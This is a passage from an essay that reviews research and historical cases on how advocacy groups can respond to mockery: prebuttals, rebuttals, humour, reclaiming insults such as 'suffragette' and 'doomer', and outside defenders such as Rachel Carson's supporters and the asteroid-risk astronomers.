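All 965 participants watched a 30-second video by Humane Watch. Some had first read a message in which the Humane Society warned them about the video and said it had spent $139.1 million on animal protection in 2018. Other versions of the message added a sentence telling readers the decision was up to them, more detail about the attackers and their motives, or both. The table shows how much less people liked the Humane Society after the video, how they rated its reputation, and how likely they said they were to share the video or respond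 well to it.

| What people saw | Fall in liking (out of 100) | Reputation (1 to 7) | Likely to spread the video (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | 23.2 | 3.88 | 3.84 |
| Basic warning, then video | 10.4 | 4.50 | 2.71 |
| Warning that left the choice to readers | 4.9 | 4.79 | 2.52 |
| Warning with details of the attackers | 7.9 | 4.78 | 2.54 |
| Warning with both | 1.3 | 5.00 | 2.48 |

Silence did much worse than any of the warnings. The differences between the warnings were less consistent, so it isn't clear that a group needs both additions. Telling readers that the choice is theirs takes little effort, though, and may suit a group accused of preaching.

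Another 431 people watched the video first and then read the Humane Society's message. Answering afterward worked almost as well as warning people in advance, so a group that did not foresee an attack can still get most of the benefit by answering it. The fall in liking did not differ detectably, the average reputation score was 4.61 compared with 4.77 for those warned in advance, and people were slightly more willing to spread the video (2.89 compared with 2.56).

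The comparison may overstate how well late replies work. The experiment took about 20 minutes, so people read the reply just after the video, before they had told a friend about it or forgotten where they had heard it. In real life, a reply may take days to arrive, and most of the video's viewers may never see it. Boman also thinks the short interval may explain why the order made so little difference.

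A real warning also carries a risk that this experiment could not detect, because everyone in it was going to see the video. A charity that emails a warning to a million people may tell most of them about an attack they would otherwise have missed, and then the calculation about newcomers to a joke applies. Prebunking makes most sense when the group is fairly sure the attack will reach the people it warns.

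Before rating the two organizations, participants had to recall which one was allegedly spreading false information. This could also have nudged people who had read the Humane Society's message toward the answers the group wanted, although it probably doesn't account for a difference of more than 20 points.

### Explaining or changing the subject

In the Humane Society experiment, each reply both disputed the charge and praised the charity's work. *Corporate Social Media* (Cade, 2016) tested the two separately. Participants imagined being investors in a company that had just announced good earnings on Twitter. An unfamiliar user then tweeted that the good result came from a change in an accounting figure that depended on managers' judgment. The company gave a plausible reason for the change, pointed to other good news in its report without mentioning the criticism, or stayed silent.

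Cade also varied whether the criticism was shown with 1 retweet or 126. It did more harm with 126, presumably because people took the retweets as a sign that others found it convincing. An explanation improved the company's standing compared with silence, especially when the criticism had 126 retweets.

If Cade's result holds for ridicule, it strengthens the case for answering famous jokes rather than obscure ones. The earlier calculation assumed that a joke does the same harm to everyone who hears it, so a better-known joke does more damage only by reaching more people. Cade's result would mean that a popular joke also does more harm to each person who hears it. A reply to a joke that looks unpopular has less harm to repair, and it may make the joke look more popular by drawing attention to it.

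Changing the subject did about as well as explaining, although Cade had expected it to fail because it ignored what people wanted to know. In a second experiment, which kept the number of retweets at 126, changing the subject again worked better than silence, whether the good news came from the company or from a news outlet. This fits the worm experiment, in which people who thought about other things rated McDonald's more favorably. But participants said they were more likely to like and retweet the explanation, so it might have spread further on a real network.

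Neither reply undid all the damage. Participants who never saw the criticism thought better of the company than any of the other groups did.

Investors are an unusual audience because they want to know whether a company will make money, and other good news helps them judge that. A bystander who has just heard that effective altruists care more about shrimp than people may find a tweet about a successful conference evasive. News about children saved from malaria would perhaps be a better change of subject, because it is much more relevant to the charge.

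### When the target hits back

A group can also answer by attacking the attacker. Experiments on candidates' advertising have tested this. Gina Garramone found in 1985 that when the target of an attack rebutted it, viewers thought worse of the opponent who had attacked, but no better of the target. In a 1988 experiment by Brian Roddy and Garramone, viewers liked a positive response better than a counterattack, but the counterattack did more to discourage them from voting for the original attacker.

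A counterattack can help a candidate in a two-person race even if it only takes votes away from his opponent. The Shrimp Welfare Project doesn't compete with *The Daily Show*, so if its founder persuaded viewers that Ronny Chieng was unfair, they might think less of Chieng without caring any more about shrimp. A counterattack is more useful to a group that competes with its mocker for something, such as a senator's vote on a bill, though the senator may only come to dislike both sides.

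Boman's results give more support for criticizing an attacker. Participants who read any of the warnings found Humane Watch less credible than did those who saw only its video, and they thought better of the Humane Society. But the warnings also included figures about the Humane Society's own work, so they did more than criticize Humane Watch. The results may not apply to ridicule either, because Humane Watch needed people to believe a claim about money, while a comedian can be funny without being credible.

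### Advice about satire and parody

The advice available to organizations about satire in particular has little evidence behind it. *Mocked and shamed* (Lim, Chia and Pang, 2019) examined five articles on satirical news sites, including one in *The Onion* about Melania Trump and one in the Australian site *The Shovel* about repeated failures of the Telstra phone network. The study used online tools to count mentions of each target and classify social media posts as positive, negative or neutral.

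Posts about Melania Trump were 68.3% negative. But she was already defending her husband over a recording in which he bragged about groping women, and people would have been angry without *The Onion*'s satire. The researchers relied on free trials of the software, so they collected the Telstra posts in October 2016, about four months after the outage. They acknowledge they could not show that the satire caused any damage.

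Lim and colleagues propose a guide with four options for responding to satire. Under the guide, an organization should join in if the satire is spreading widely and doing little harm, and do nothing if it is harmless and people will soon lose interest. It should clarify the facts if many people are confused, and refute the satire only in serious cases, such as when it concerns the organization's ethics or dealings with the law. Lim and colleagues say nobody has tested the guide in real situations, and in their five cases they didn't compare organizations that followed it with others that didn't.

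The guide is sensible enough for a phone company, whose customers usually joke about its service. It is harder for an advocacy group to use, because jokes about such a group are so often about its ethics. "Shrimp over families" would fall under the guide's exception for serious matters, as would most of the mockery the group receives.

*Response strategies to maintain emotional resonant brand reputations* (2022) deals with parody accounts, which imitate a company on social media. It recommends bantering with them when they intend only harmless fun, and warns that threats and lawsuits can easily provoke an angry reaction. The advice comes from a survey of 207 social media experts, who were predicting how audiences would react. Professionals who write witty posts for a living might overestimate how well such posts work.

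Honisch and Más Manchón asked people who would receive such replies, and humor ranked last. The two findings may both be right, since one concerns friendly parodies and the other concerns accusations of bad conduct. A group would then have to decide whether it is facing a friendly parody or an accusation, although a single joke about shrimp can be both.

### Companies can change their products

Reform did best in the experiments on fictional companies, and real companies can often reform. If people object to a chemical, H&M can use a different one and keep selling clothes. Customers didn't choose H&M for the chemical, and most will never notice the change.

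An advocacy group can reform in the same way when it is criticized for how it works, for example by publishing its accounts, replacing a director or ending rallies outside laboratories. But it can't answer criticism of its central message this way without giving up its cause. If the Shrimp Welfare Project switched to helping cats, the jokes about shrimp would stop and its reputation might improve, but shrimp would lose one of their few defenders.

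Other groups are somewhere in between. A large funder could drop its shrimp grants and keep funding malaria work, so reform looks easy. But some of its donors support it because it follows arguments to unpopular conclusions, and they may ask what else it would drop to avoid ridicule. Opponents may also learn that mockery works. The experiments measured neither reaction, because they used a fictional IT supplier that had no supporters to disappoint and faced no further attacks.

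The experiments also mainly measured outcomes that matter to companies, such as reputation and people's willingness to buy or invest. A company with a better reputation usually sells more, but public opinion of an advocacy group can differ from the success of its cause. A group may reasonably accept being disliked if its arguments are slowly persuading people.

A group that cannot give up its central belief can still explain it, which is close to what Honisch and Más Manchón called refutation. Refutation did worse than reform, but that comparison is of little use to a group that cannot reform. Such a group needs to know whether explaining an unpopular belief is better than silence, and the experiments on companies hardly address that. Schmid and Betsch's work on science deniers is more relevant, because advocates there defended vaccination itself and did better than if they had stayed away.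 However, vaccination already had broad public support, unlike shrimp welfare.

The Humane Society experiment has a similar limit, although it used a real advocacy group. Before the attack, participants rated the charity at about 77 out of 100. The accusation in the video was that the charity failed to help animals. Both sides therefore assumed that helping animals was good, and the charity could reply by showing how much it had spent on them. People who mock the Shrimp Welfare Project ridicule it for helping shrimp at all. Evidence that it helps them very efficiently would not answer that criticism, and some viewers would find it even funnier.

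## Joking back and adopting the insult

Humor ranked last when fictional companies used it to answer complaints about their conduct, but it may work better as an answer to a joke. Groups can joke back in several ways, and they concede much more in some than in others.

Suppose a comedian says that the founder of the Shrimp Welfare Project loves shrimp more than his own children. The founder could joke back that his children have started dressing as shrimp to get his attention. Bystanders may conclude that he is at ease and knows how odd his job looks. Conceding that the job is funny does him little harm, but anyone who misses the irony may think he neglects his children.

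He could also mock the comedian back, by offering to help with the act because his charity specializes in making slow deaths less painful. He would concede nothing and show that he isn't intimidated. But he wouldn't answer the charge either, and people who like the comedian may take offense. He may also lose some trust, like the satirical scientist whom listeners found aggressive.

Finally, the charity's donors could start calling themselves Shrimp People. This would show bystanders that they are not ashamed and give supporters a shared identity. But it concedes the most, because people would still use the name after they had forgotten a joke. They would also use it for members who never agreed to it.

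Some replies joke back and adopt the insult at once. During a presidential debate in 1984, a journalist asked Ronald Reagan, who was 73, whether he was too old for the job. Reagan promised not to exploit his opponent's "youth and inexperience", which made fun of both men's ages. He won 49 states, but he had been well ahead before the debate.

### What a funny reply does for the group's own side

Two experiments tested how women react to humorous replies to sexism. Women belong to the group under attack, so they resemble supporters more than bystanders. In one experiment, 224 women imagined an office where Mark tells his colleague Laura to smile more because it takes fewer muscles than frowning. Laura replies with a joke (she hadn't known he cared so much about energy consumption), a direct answer (she smiles when she chooses to) or an apology for being a downer. The table shows the average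 ratings on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Laura's reply | How powerful she seemed | How enraging the situation was |
|---|---|---|
| Joke | 4.52 | 2.70 |
| Direct answer | 4.78 | 3.41 |
| Apology | 2.45 | 3.27 |

The joke and the direct answer made Laura seem equally powerful, and far more powerful than the apology did. The joke left participants less angry than the direct answer did. Their willingness to sign petitions, demonstrate or otherwise act for women's rights was about the same whatever Laura said.

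The researchers think two effects canceled out. They think a powerful-looking woman makes other women more confident that they can change things together, while laughter reduces the anger that would move them to act. This is plausible, but in the office experiment, confidence in women as a group and anger at men did not differ detectably between the replies.

In the other experiment, 374 women watched the comedian Hannah Gadsby joke about men who tell people to smile, speak seriously about sexual assault, or joke about Americans and guns. The clips again made no difference to their willingness to act. The serious clip made them angrier than the joke about smiling did, but sexual assault is a much graver subject.

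Kale and Sayin (2024) argue in *Impressive Insults* that self-deprecating advertisements can help companies build trust with customers. An advocacy group has to be more careful about what it mocks. A shrimp welfare charity can joke about its founder's shrimp costume without weakening its case, but if it jokes that shrimp don't matter, it undermines the point it most needs people to accept.

### The Latter-day Saints and *The Book of Mormon*

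*The Book of Mormon*, a musical by the creators of the cartoon *South Park* and the songwriter Robert Lopez, opened on Broadway in March 2011. It portrays Mormon missionaries as cheerful young men who believe absurd things. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints did not protest or ask people to stay away. It said in a one-sentence statement that the show might entertain people for an evening, but that the Book of Mormon itself would change their lives forever. When the musical reached Los Angeles in 2012, the church bought advertisements in the theater program with slogans such as "The book is always better".

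The slogan is a mild joke that doesn't attack the writers or concede anything about the missionaries. The placement was also clever. People reading the program were about to see the mockery anyway, so the church could answer it without introducing anyone new to it, except through news reports about the advertisements.

It is much harder to say what the church gained. A few people have described joining after the musical made them curious. The church reported about 281,000 converts worldwide in 2011, 272,000 in 2012 and 283,000 in 2013. It also had about 40% more missionaries at the end of 2013 than a year earlier, because it had lowered the minimum age. Most converts had probably never seen the show, so a small effect in either direction would not be visible in the totals.

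Opinion surveys don't show whether the church's restraint helped, either. When the Pew Research Center asked Americans to rate religious groups from 0 to 100, the average for Mormons rose from 48 in 2014 to 54 in 2017, but the ratings of most other groups rose too. Mitt Romney, a Mormon, had also run for president in 2012. The church's restraint may still have prevented further ridicule, since an angry statement would have given the show's writers and late-night comedians new material.

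The church was also running an advertising campaign called "I'm a Mormon", in which ordinary members introduced themselves. "Mormon" began in the 1830s as outsiders' nickname for people who believed in the Book of Mormon, and members gradually took it up. In 2018 the church's president, Russell Nelson, asked everyone to stop using it. He objected that such nicknames left out the name of Jesus Christ, and called the omission "a major victory for Satan". By then the word was hardly an insult, but it still described members by the belief outsiders found strangest.

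### Experiments on taking the insult as a name

Reappropriation is a group's adoption of an insult aimed at it as its own name. The psychologist Adam Galinsky and his colleagues reported ten experiments on it in *The Reappropriation of Stigmatizing Labels* (2013). They describe a process that feeds itself:

1. A group that others look down on gains some power.
2. Its members become more willing to use the insult for themselves.
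3. They feel more powerful, and observers see both them and their group as more powerful.
4. The word comes to seem less negative.

The Association for Psychological Science's *How To Defuse a Hateful Slur* describes an experiment in which volunteers thought of a slur for a group they belonged to. Half then recalled a time when the group had power, and half recalled a time when it was powerless. Those who recalled the group having power were much more willing to apply the slur to themselves. In a similar experiment, feeling powerful as an individual did not have this effect.

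*From self to ingroup reclaiming of homophobic epithets* (Bianchi, Carnaghi and colleagues, 2024) reports that two of the later experiments, which averaged about 74 participants, found effects of between 0.52 and 0.65 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a typical person in one group scores higher than about 70% of the people in the other. The effects appeared only with derogatory words, not when people called themselves women or straight.

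Bianchi and colleagues repeated the procedure with 158 men, nearly all of them gay, mostly from Portugal and English-speaking countries. Each man recalled or imagined someone using a homophobic slur about him, and the researchers decided at random who the speaker should be. The men then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, the word and how powerful they had felt.

| Who used the slur | How negative it seemed | How powerful he felt |
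|---|---|---|
| The man himself | 4.33 | 5.19 |
| Another gay man | 3.93 | 4.24 |
| A straight man | 6.25 | 2.92 |

These differences are large, but the men were remembering very different events. One may have thought of a joke among friends, and another of a threat in the street. The results therefore don't show that a man who calls himself by the slur will be less hurt when a stranger later shouts it at him.

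Advocacy groups need to know more about how observers react, and the findings on this conflict. Klysing, Braun and colleagues (2024), in *The Use and Perception of Reclaimed Group Labels*, had 276 people read about a gay man or a lesbian who used a neutral, reclaimed or derogatory word for themselves. The derogatory word did not make either seem more powerful. It lowered the gay man's perceived agency (roughly, how assertive and independent he seemed), but did not make him seem less influential or effective.

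In seven studies described in Kellogg Insight's *To Reclaim a Slur or Reject It?* (2026), Gloria Cheng, Jennifer Whitson and Cynthia Wang compared people who said "I am" followed by a slur with people who said "I am not". Observers found the slur less negative when the speaker claimed it than when the speaker rejected it. But they also liked the speaker less for claiming it, and thought the speaker less deserving of a job or promotion.

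In one of these studies, participants believed they were chatting online with a woman named Minji. She mentioned her blog, whose title either claimed or rejected a slur against Asians. Participants were less willing to let her lead their next task when the title claimed the slur. In general, the backlash came mainly from observers who thought existing social hierarchies were fair.

A movement might therefore gain from adopting an insult while its spokesperson loses, which matters a lot if the spokesperson also has to persuade senators. Comparing the replies "I am" and "I am not" doesn't show whether ignoring the insult would have been better than either.

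### Jerks on T-shirts

Racial and homophobic slurs attack people for what they are, while advocacy groups are mostly insulted for what they believe or do. Research on companies offers a closer comparison. The University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *‘Bunch of jerks’* describes how the Carolina Hurricanes, a hockey team criticized for its celebrations on the ice, printed the insult "bunch of jerks" on a T-shirt, which became the best-selling merchandise in the team's history.

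Du, Zhou and Cutright (2025) found in *Bunch of jerks* that brands could attract more interest and better opinions by repeating an insult word for word, because doing so made them seem confident and funny. Business Report's *How humor can sometimes beat denial in responding to bad reviews* describes a Facebook experiment with more than 27,000 users. When a fictitious retailer's advertisement embraced an insulting one-star review, 7.12% of users clicked on it, compared with 5.62% when it denied the criticism.

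Clicks measure attention, and people may click on something they dislike. Another test measured opinion. A social media user had called the television network MTV "overly dramatic", and people who saw MTV merchandise with that phrase on it rated the network more favorably than people who learned that it had ignored the comment, denied it or apologized.

The method worked only if the insult seemed unjustified and harmless. Zhou's earlier summary, also called *Bunch of Jerks*, specifies that the insult must not be about morals. "Shrimp over families" would not qualify, because it accuses effective altruists of caring about the wrong things. A T-shirt with the phrase on it would amuse people who already thought the accusation silly, but others might take it as an admission that the accusation is true.

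### "Suffragette"

In January 1906 the *Daily Mail*, a British newspaper, coined "suffragette" to belittle the members of the Women's Social and Political Union (WSPU), which Emmeline Pankhurst had founded in 1903 to win votes for women. The "-ette" ending made them sound small and not quite genuine, as in "leatherette". The women adopted the word, and some pronounced it with a hard "g" so that it contained "get", because they meant to get the vote that suffragists only wanted. In 1912 the WSPU launched a newspaper called *The Suffragette*.

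The name was useful because it distinguished the WSPU from the law-abiding suffragists, who had been campaigning for decades. A woman could also call herself a suffragette without accepting that women were unfit to vote.

But the campaign had become news before its members were called suffragettes. In October 1905 Christabel Pankhurst and Annie Kenney disrupted a political meeting in Manchester and went to prison rather than pay fines. Later, WSPU members marched, smashed windows, set fire to buildings and went on hunger strike. These actions gave people much stronger reasons to admire or hate them than the name did.

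Even the effect of the campaign is disputed. In May 1911 members of Parliament voted 255 to 88 for a bill to give some women the vote. In March 1912, weeks after the WSPU had broken windows across central London, they rejected a similar bill by 222 to 208. The window-breaking probably lost the bill some votes, but Irish members had their own reasons for turning against it. Parliament gave the vote to many women over 30 in 1918, more than three years after the WSPU suspended its militant campaign because of the war.

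American campaigners mostly rejected the word "suffragette" and called themselves suffragists, and they won the vote nationally in 1920. Britain and the United States differed in too many ways to compare the effects of the two names fairly, but the American victory shows that a movement can win without adopting the insult.

Popa-Wyatt's *Reclamation* describes three stages in which individuals first adopt an insult, then the group does, and finally outsiders accept its new meaning. "Suffragette" reached the last stage, and many people now use it for anyone who campaigned for women's votes, including the suffragists who disapproved of window-breaking.

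### "Doomer"

A "doomer" is someone who thinks AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. TechTarget, a technology news site, reports that people use the word more often as an insult than to describe themselves. But some people who work on AI safety use it as a handy word for colleagues with a certain cluster of beliefs.

One argument for refusing the label "doomer" is that it turns a conclusion into an identity. A woman who thinks there is a 60% chance that AI will kill everyone should be able to lower her estimate if she sees reassuring evidence. But if she has spent three years as a well-known doomer, with doomer friends, changing her mind may feel like switching sides. The label also lets her opponents dismiss her as a doomer without considering her argument.

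The word "doomer" also lumps together people who disagree. Suppose three people put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 5%, 60% and 100%. The first might want more safety research, the second might want to stop companies from building more powerful systems, and the third might see no point in doing anything. Critics could call all three doomers, although hardly anyone concerned about AI holds the third view. In arguments about climate change, however, the word often means someone who thinks it is too late to act, so people who know it from there may not understand why AI doomers lobby for new laws.

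People who accept the word reply that a movement spending tens of millions of dollars a year on politics needs a short name, and that nobody has agreed on a better one. "AI safety" now covers programs that have little to do with extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky promoted "AI notkilleveryoneism", but few people adopted it. "AI pessimist" would include critics who expect AI to do a lot of harm but find talk of extinction ridiculous. Another proposal has four names, from "AGI risk fractionalists", who put the risk below 2%, to the "AGI-grim", who put it above 80%. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a human's.) These names are clearer, but a journalist would have to explain them every time.

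This is a good argument for tolerating the word when other people use it, but a weaker one for adopting it. An organization can usually say what it wants, such as a treaty on advanced AI, without naming the group of people who want it. Some members of the LessWrong community point to "rats", a nickname for rationalists that is no longer very insulting. But people may well take "doomer" literally, which nobody does with "rats".

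Others would ignore the label "doomer". They blame the hostility on social media, which rewards people for attacking the other side, and expect any new name to attract the same contempt. Complaining about the word would also invite critics to complain about being called "AI risk deniers". The drawback of ignoring it is that bystanders may keep thinking doomers have given up. A spokesperson can correct that without arguing about the name by saying, "I think we can prevent this, which is why I'm here".

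No experiment seems to have tested any of these options. A simple one would show people the same warning about AI from a speaker who says "I'm a doomer", says "I'm not a doomer", or ignores an interviewer's use of the word. The researchers would need to ask separately what people thought of the speaker and how dangerous they thought AI was. If Cheng, Whitson and Wang's results carried over, a speaker who claimed the word would make it seem less negative than one who rejected it, but would also be less liked. Their results give no basis for predicting how people would respond to a speaker who ignored it.

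### When adopting an insult is likely to fail

An insult is a poor name for a group to adopt if it contains the claim in dispute. The Carolina Hurricanes could call themselves jerks without conceding anything about how well they played hockey. But someone who says "I'm a doomer" seems to be saying either that doom is coming, which she still has to prove, or that nobody can stop it, which she probably doesn't believe.

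Reappropriation also tends to fail when people think the contempt is deserved. Popa-Wyatt notes that the effects in Galinsky's research did not appear for labels such as "Nazi", or for groups that seemed to have too little power. A small charity might therefore gain less from adopting an insult than a famous movement would. Supporters can embrace an insult even when bystanders think it is deserved. In 2016 Hillary Clinton made a moral charge when she said that half of Donald Trump's supporters belonged in a "basket of deplorables", and many of them proudly adopted the word. Doing so probably raised their spirits, but that doesn't mean it won over anyone who agreed with Clinton.

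The irony also depends on bystanders knowing that the name began as an insult. If only one in ten has heard it used that way, the other nine will read "Shrimp People" as the group's description of itself. Very few Americans know what effective altruism is, so its supporters would run this risk with almost any label.

Members of a group may disagree about adopting an insult as their name. Activists deliberately adopted "queer" as a political act around 1990, and some gay people still reject it because they remember it as a slur. If half of an organization's staff call themselves doomers and the rest object, journalists will probably use the word for all of them.

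## Outside defenders and accumulated evidence

A group that cannot give up its central belief might do better to let other people defend it. The argument for this has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A mocked group has an interest in its own defense.
2. Audiences discount what people say in their own interest.
3. A defense by outsiders should therefore persuade more.

The first premise is hard to dispute, because the Shrimp Welfare Project depends on donations and would want people to think well of it whether or not the jokes were fair. Bystanders can work that out without knowing anything about shrimp. Experiments have tested the second premise. The conclusion is weaker than it looks, because it also assumes that the outsiders know the subject and that people will still see them as outsiders once they take the group's side.

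### Do people discount interested speakers?

In 2013 Guillory and Geraci told people that a politician had taken a bribe, and later that he had not. The correction worked better when it came from someone trustworthy, but the speaker's expertise seemed to make no difference. Ecker and Antonio (2021) tested the same question in *Can you believe it?* and got similar results.

This is odd, because people usually listen to experts. Susmann and Wegener (2022) suggest an explanation in *The independent effects of source expertise and trustworthiness on retraction believability*. In one of the bribery experiments, two of the three experts were the politician and his campaign manager, who were in the best position to know about the bribe but also had the most to gain from denying it.

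To separate knowledge from self-interest, Susmann and Wegener gave 226 people a version of the warehouse fire story in which the correction came from a police investigator who had found no evidence of stored paint or gas cylinders. The investigator had either more than 20 years' experience or less than a year's. Some participants also learned that he owned a lot of stock in the company, and that the stock would lose value if the paint and cylinders had been there. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated his trustworthiness at about 5.9 if they hadn't been told about the stock and 3.5 if they had.

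Experience made a speaker's correction more believable, but only when he had no stake in the company. When he had one, people believed the veteran slightly less than the beginner, perhaps because an expert who seems to be lying for money is especially disappointing. A second experiment, with 353 students, again found that expertise helped only a speaker with nothing to gain. A reputation for honesty helped whether or not he owned stock, but about half as much if he did.

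In the first experiment, Susmann and Wegener found that people believed the investigator slightly more when he owned stock, after adjusting for how much they trusted him. This didn't fit the other results, and the researchers put little weight on it because they found the opposite in the second experiment.

If these results carry over to ridicule, a shrimp charity that employs a marine biologist gets little benefit from her credentials when she answers a joke. The same statement could be more convincing from a university biologist with no connection to the charity. If the charity paid the university biologist to make it, that advantage would disappear once a journalist found out.

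But people can discount a speaker and still learn something from her. The Humane Society's own warnings about Humane Watch still prevented more than half of the fall in liking. A group can also reply whenever it wants, without waiting for an outsider who may never defend it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the group's reply reaches 10,000 bystanders and persuades 10% of them, while an outsider's reply reaches only 2,000 but persuades 20%. The group would win over 1,000 people and the outsider 400.

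Outsiders may also stop looking neutral once they step in. PsyPost's *People trust journalists less when they debunk misinformation* describes research in which people trusted journalists less for correcting a claim than for confirming one, even when the correction changed their minds. They were also more likely to suspect journalists who made corrections of pushing an agenda or wanting attention. How an outsider presents a correction may matter. A preregistered experiment, *Corrections of Scientific Misinformation are Impacted by Source Traits*, found that corrections worked better when labeled a "fact-check" than when presented as one side of a scientific disagreement.

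Insiders face a similar drawback when they correct their own mistakes. *The Corrections Dilemma* (News Co/Lab, 2023) describes an experiment with 2,862 people in which a broadcaster that retracted a false tweet made people's beliefs more accurate but lost some of their trust.

### When people distrust the kind of person who is speaking

People may disbelieve a reply for reasons other than self-interest. In October 2021, Naunov showed 1,350 Russians fictitious news articles about a protest over the economy (*The Effect of Protesters' Gender on Public Reactions to Protests*, *American Political Science Review*, 2024). Depending on the article, most of the protesters were men, women, women who emphasized that they were mothers and wives, or women who called themselves strong feminists. Naunov describes the mothers as complying with patriarchy and the feminists as defying it.

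Participants first read about the protest without learning how the police had responded. They expected the feminists to be about as peaceful as the mothers, and more peaceful than the men. They then read a second article, in which the police had broken up the protest. The authorities said the protesters had been violent, and the protesters said they had been peaceful. Participants now rated the feminists as 0.62 points more violent than the mothers on a 7-point scale. They were also more willing to justify what the police had done.

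Participants had also rated the feminists as more immoral than the mothers, by 0.62 points on a 5-point scale. Statistically, this gap accounted for all of the difference in how much they believed the authorities and over 70% of the difference in how much they justified the crackdown. However, Naunov had not planned this analysis in advance. The study also could not randomly assign people to find the protesters immoral, so something else about feminists may have made people both disapprove of them and doubt their account. The Russian government also campaigns against feminism, so the effect might be smaller elsewhere.

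All the protesters had the same interest in denying violence, so self-interest doesn't explain why people believed the mothers more. The feminists' denial was weaker because of what people already thought of feminists. A caricature that makes a group seem immoral might do the same damage before anyone accuses it of anything specific. Suppose people laugh at "shrimp over families," and a month later a newspaper wrongly accuses an effective altruist charity of misusing donations. The charity's denial may be accurate and well documented, but some readers will already have decided that its staff have bad values.

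This is a reason to take a joke seriously even if it contains no claim to rebut. It also means the people most affected by a caricature may be the hardest for the group itself to reach. Nobody mocked the protesters in Naunov's articles, though, so this is an extrapolation. Naunov also left open whether mothers could protect feminists by joining their protests as allies. The mothers might lend the feminists some credibility, or they might lose their own.

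### Rachel Carson

Three historical cases show what outside support has looked like. In *Silent Spring* (1962), the biologist Rachel Carson argued that people were poisoning wildlife and themselves by using pesticides such as DDT too freely. In her first chapter, she imagined a town where no birds sang. Monsanto, which made pesticides, parodied the chapter in "The Desolate Year", about a starving world without chemicals, and sent out 5,000 copies, according to Macmillan's *From Silent Spring To Noisy Summer*. The parody caricatured Carson's position, since she had written that she did not want to end all use of insecticides.

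Other attacks were more personal. National History Day quotes a *Time* reviewer who called her argument "hysterically overemphatic". A lawyer for Velsicol, another manufacturer, suggested that she was a communist sympathizer, and the company threatened to sue her publishers. Environment & Society Portal's *Industrial and Agricultural Interests Fight Back* describes an October 1963 trade magazine cover that shows a witch flying past on a broomstick while industry spokesmen lecture Uncle Sam.

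Carson replied on national television in April 1963, in a CBS documentary that also interviewed Robert White-Stevens, a scientist who spoke for the industry. White-Stevens said that modern scientists believed man was steadily controlling nature. Carson's answer, quoted in The Art and Popular Culture Encyclopedia's *CBS Reports*, was a mild joke that also explained her objection. She said that such people seemed to think man's arrival had "repealed" the balance of nature.

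The following month, President Kennedy's science advisers published a report on pesticides that strongly supported Carson's findings, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Why Rachel Carson's Silent Spring Still Resonates Today*. The advisers fit the argument for outside defenders well because they were experts and earned nothing from her book, while the companies attacking her had an obvious financial interest. In 1972 the government banned most uses of DDT.

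The order of events makes it doubtful that Carson won this support by answering the mockery. Kennedy told reporters in August 1962 that the government was already looking into pesticides because of her book, and Monsanto's parody did not appear until that fall. The book's evidence had therefore interested officials before there was a parody to answer. The broadcast may have made it harder for them to ignore the advisers' report, but its effect is difficult to separate from that of the report itself.

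The ban has other explanations, too. In 1962 Americans learned that thalidomide, a drug sold in other countries for morning sickness, had caused severe birth defects, which made them warier of new chemicals. Insects were becoming resistant to DDT, and American farmers had been using less of it since 1959. In the nine years between the report and the ban, scientists found more evidence of harm to birds, and environmental lawyers took the matter to court. Carson's broader cause did less well. Origins, a history site at Ohio State University, describes heavy use of the weedkiller glyphosate decades after her death.

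### Asteroids and the "giggle factor"

By 1990 astronomers had a good idea of how often large asteroids hit the Earth, but many people found the subject funny. Chapman (1998), an astronomer who took part in many of the events, calls this the "giggle factor" in his *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard*. When Vice President Dan Quayle voiced concern about asteroids in a speech, columnists and humorists mocked him.

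Astronomers mostly replied by calculating the risk. Chapman and his colleague David Morrison compared it with familiar dangers, such as fireworks accidents and food poisoning. Averaged over a very long time, impacts kill hundreds of people a year worldwide, about as many as some ordinary natural disasters, but in almost every year they kill nobody. This answered the objection that no one knew anybody who had been killed by an asteroid. George Brown, who chaired the House science committee, raised that objection at a hearing in March 1993 before explaining why Congress should care anyway. Morrison later published Brown's remarks.

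Brown's committee already supported the astronomers. In 1990, after a professional society of aerospace engineers lobbied for it, the committee had told NASA to study how to find dangerous asteroids and how to deflect them. Morrison chaired the first study, which produced the Spaceguard report in 1992. The report proposed six telescopes that would find 90% of the Earth-crossing asteroids wider than a kilometer in 25 years. They would cost $50 million to build and about $10 million a year to run.

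The study of asteroid deflection went badly. At a workshop in Los Alamos, weapons scientists proposed using missile defense technology against small asteroids that would have burned up harmlessly in the atmosphere. Edward Teller, who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, wanted to practice by deflecting an asteroid with a bomb. The organizers kept reporters out, which made the reporters more suspicious. Many people concluded that the laboratories wanted a new enemy now that the Cold War was over, and the *Wall Street Journal* ran the headline "Never mind the peace dividend, the killer asteroids are coming!"

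The astronomers had gained powerful outside defenders with an obvious interest of their own, and the ridicule got worse. NASA printed few copies of the two reports and did not publicize them. It was reluctant partly for a reason unrelated to the ridicule. The official in charge thought asteroid searches would compete for money with the basic research he preferred.

In July 1994 pieces of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 crashed into Jupiter, leaving black spots as large as the Earth that people could see through backyard telescopes. Congress asked NASA for a new plan before the impacts had ended. According to Chapman, the committee took nearly a year to report, and by then the public had lost interest and Brown's party had lost control of the House. NASA sent the report to Congress with a recommendation not to start the survey, and Congress held no hearings on it. His account is much slower than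 the usual story, as in Newsweek's *Planning Planetary Defense Against Asteroids* (2014), in which alarmed legislators responded by funding the search.

Congress returned to the subject in 1998. In March astronomers mistakenly announced that a mile-wide asteroid had a small chance of hitting the Earth in 2028, and two films about impacts were due that summer. At hearings in May, members of both parties criticized NASA for neglecting the danger, and NASA promised to do more. By then it had set a goal of finding 90% of the kilometer-wide asteroids within ten years. A 2005 law named after Brown required it to look for much smaller ones as well, and in 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into an asteroid and changed its orbit.

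The comet clearly helped, but Congress had first acted four years before it, and the plan had stalled a year after it. Persistent lobbying, a few committed members and their staff, and the false alarm all seem to have mattered too. Chapman may overrate the astronomers' contribution (he calls a chapter of his own book "a critical influence"). Morrison, in *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids* (2002), told a congressional committee that ten years earlier the work had very little support outside that committee. A poll at the time found that only a quarter of Americans had heard of the danger. Most of the early progress therefore happened without the public's involvement and while the ridicule continued.

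### The search for extraterrestrial intelligence

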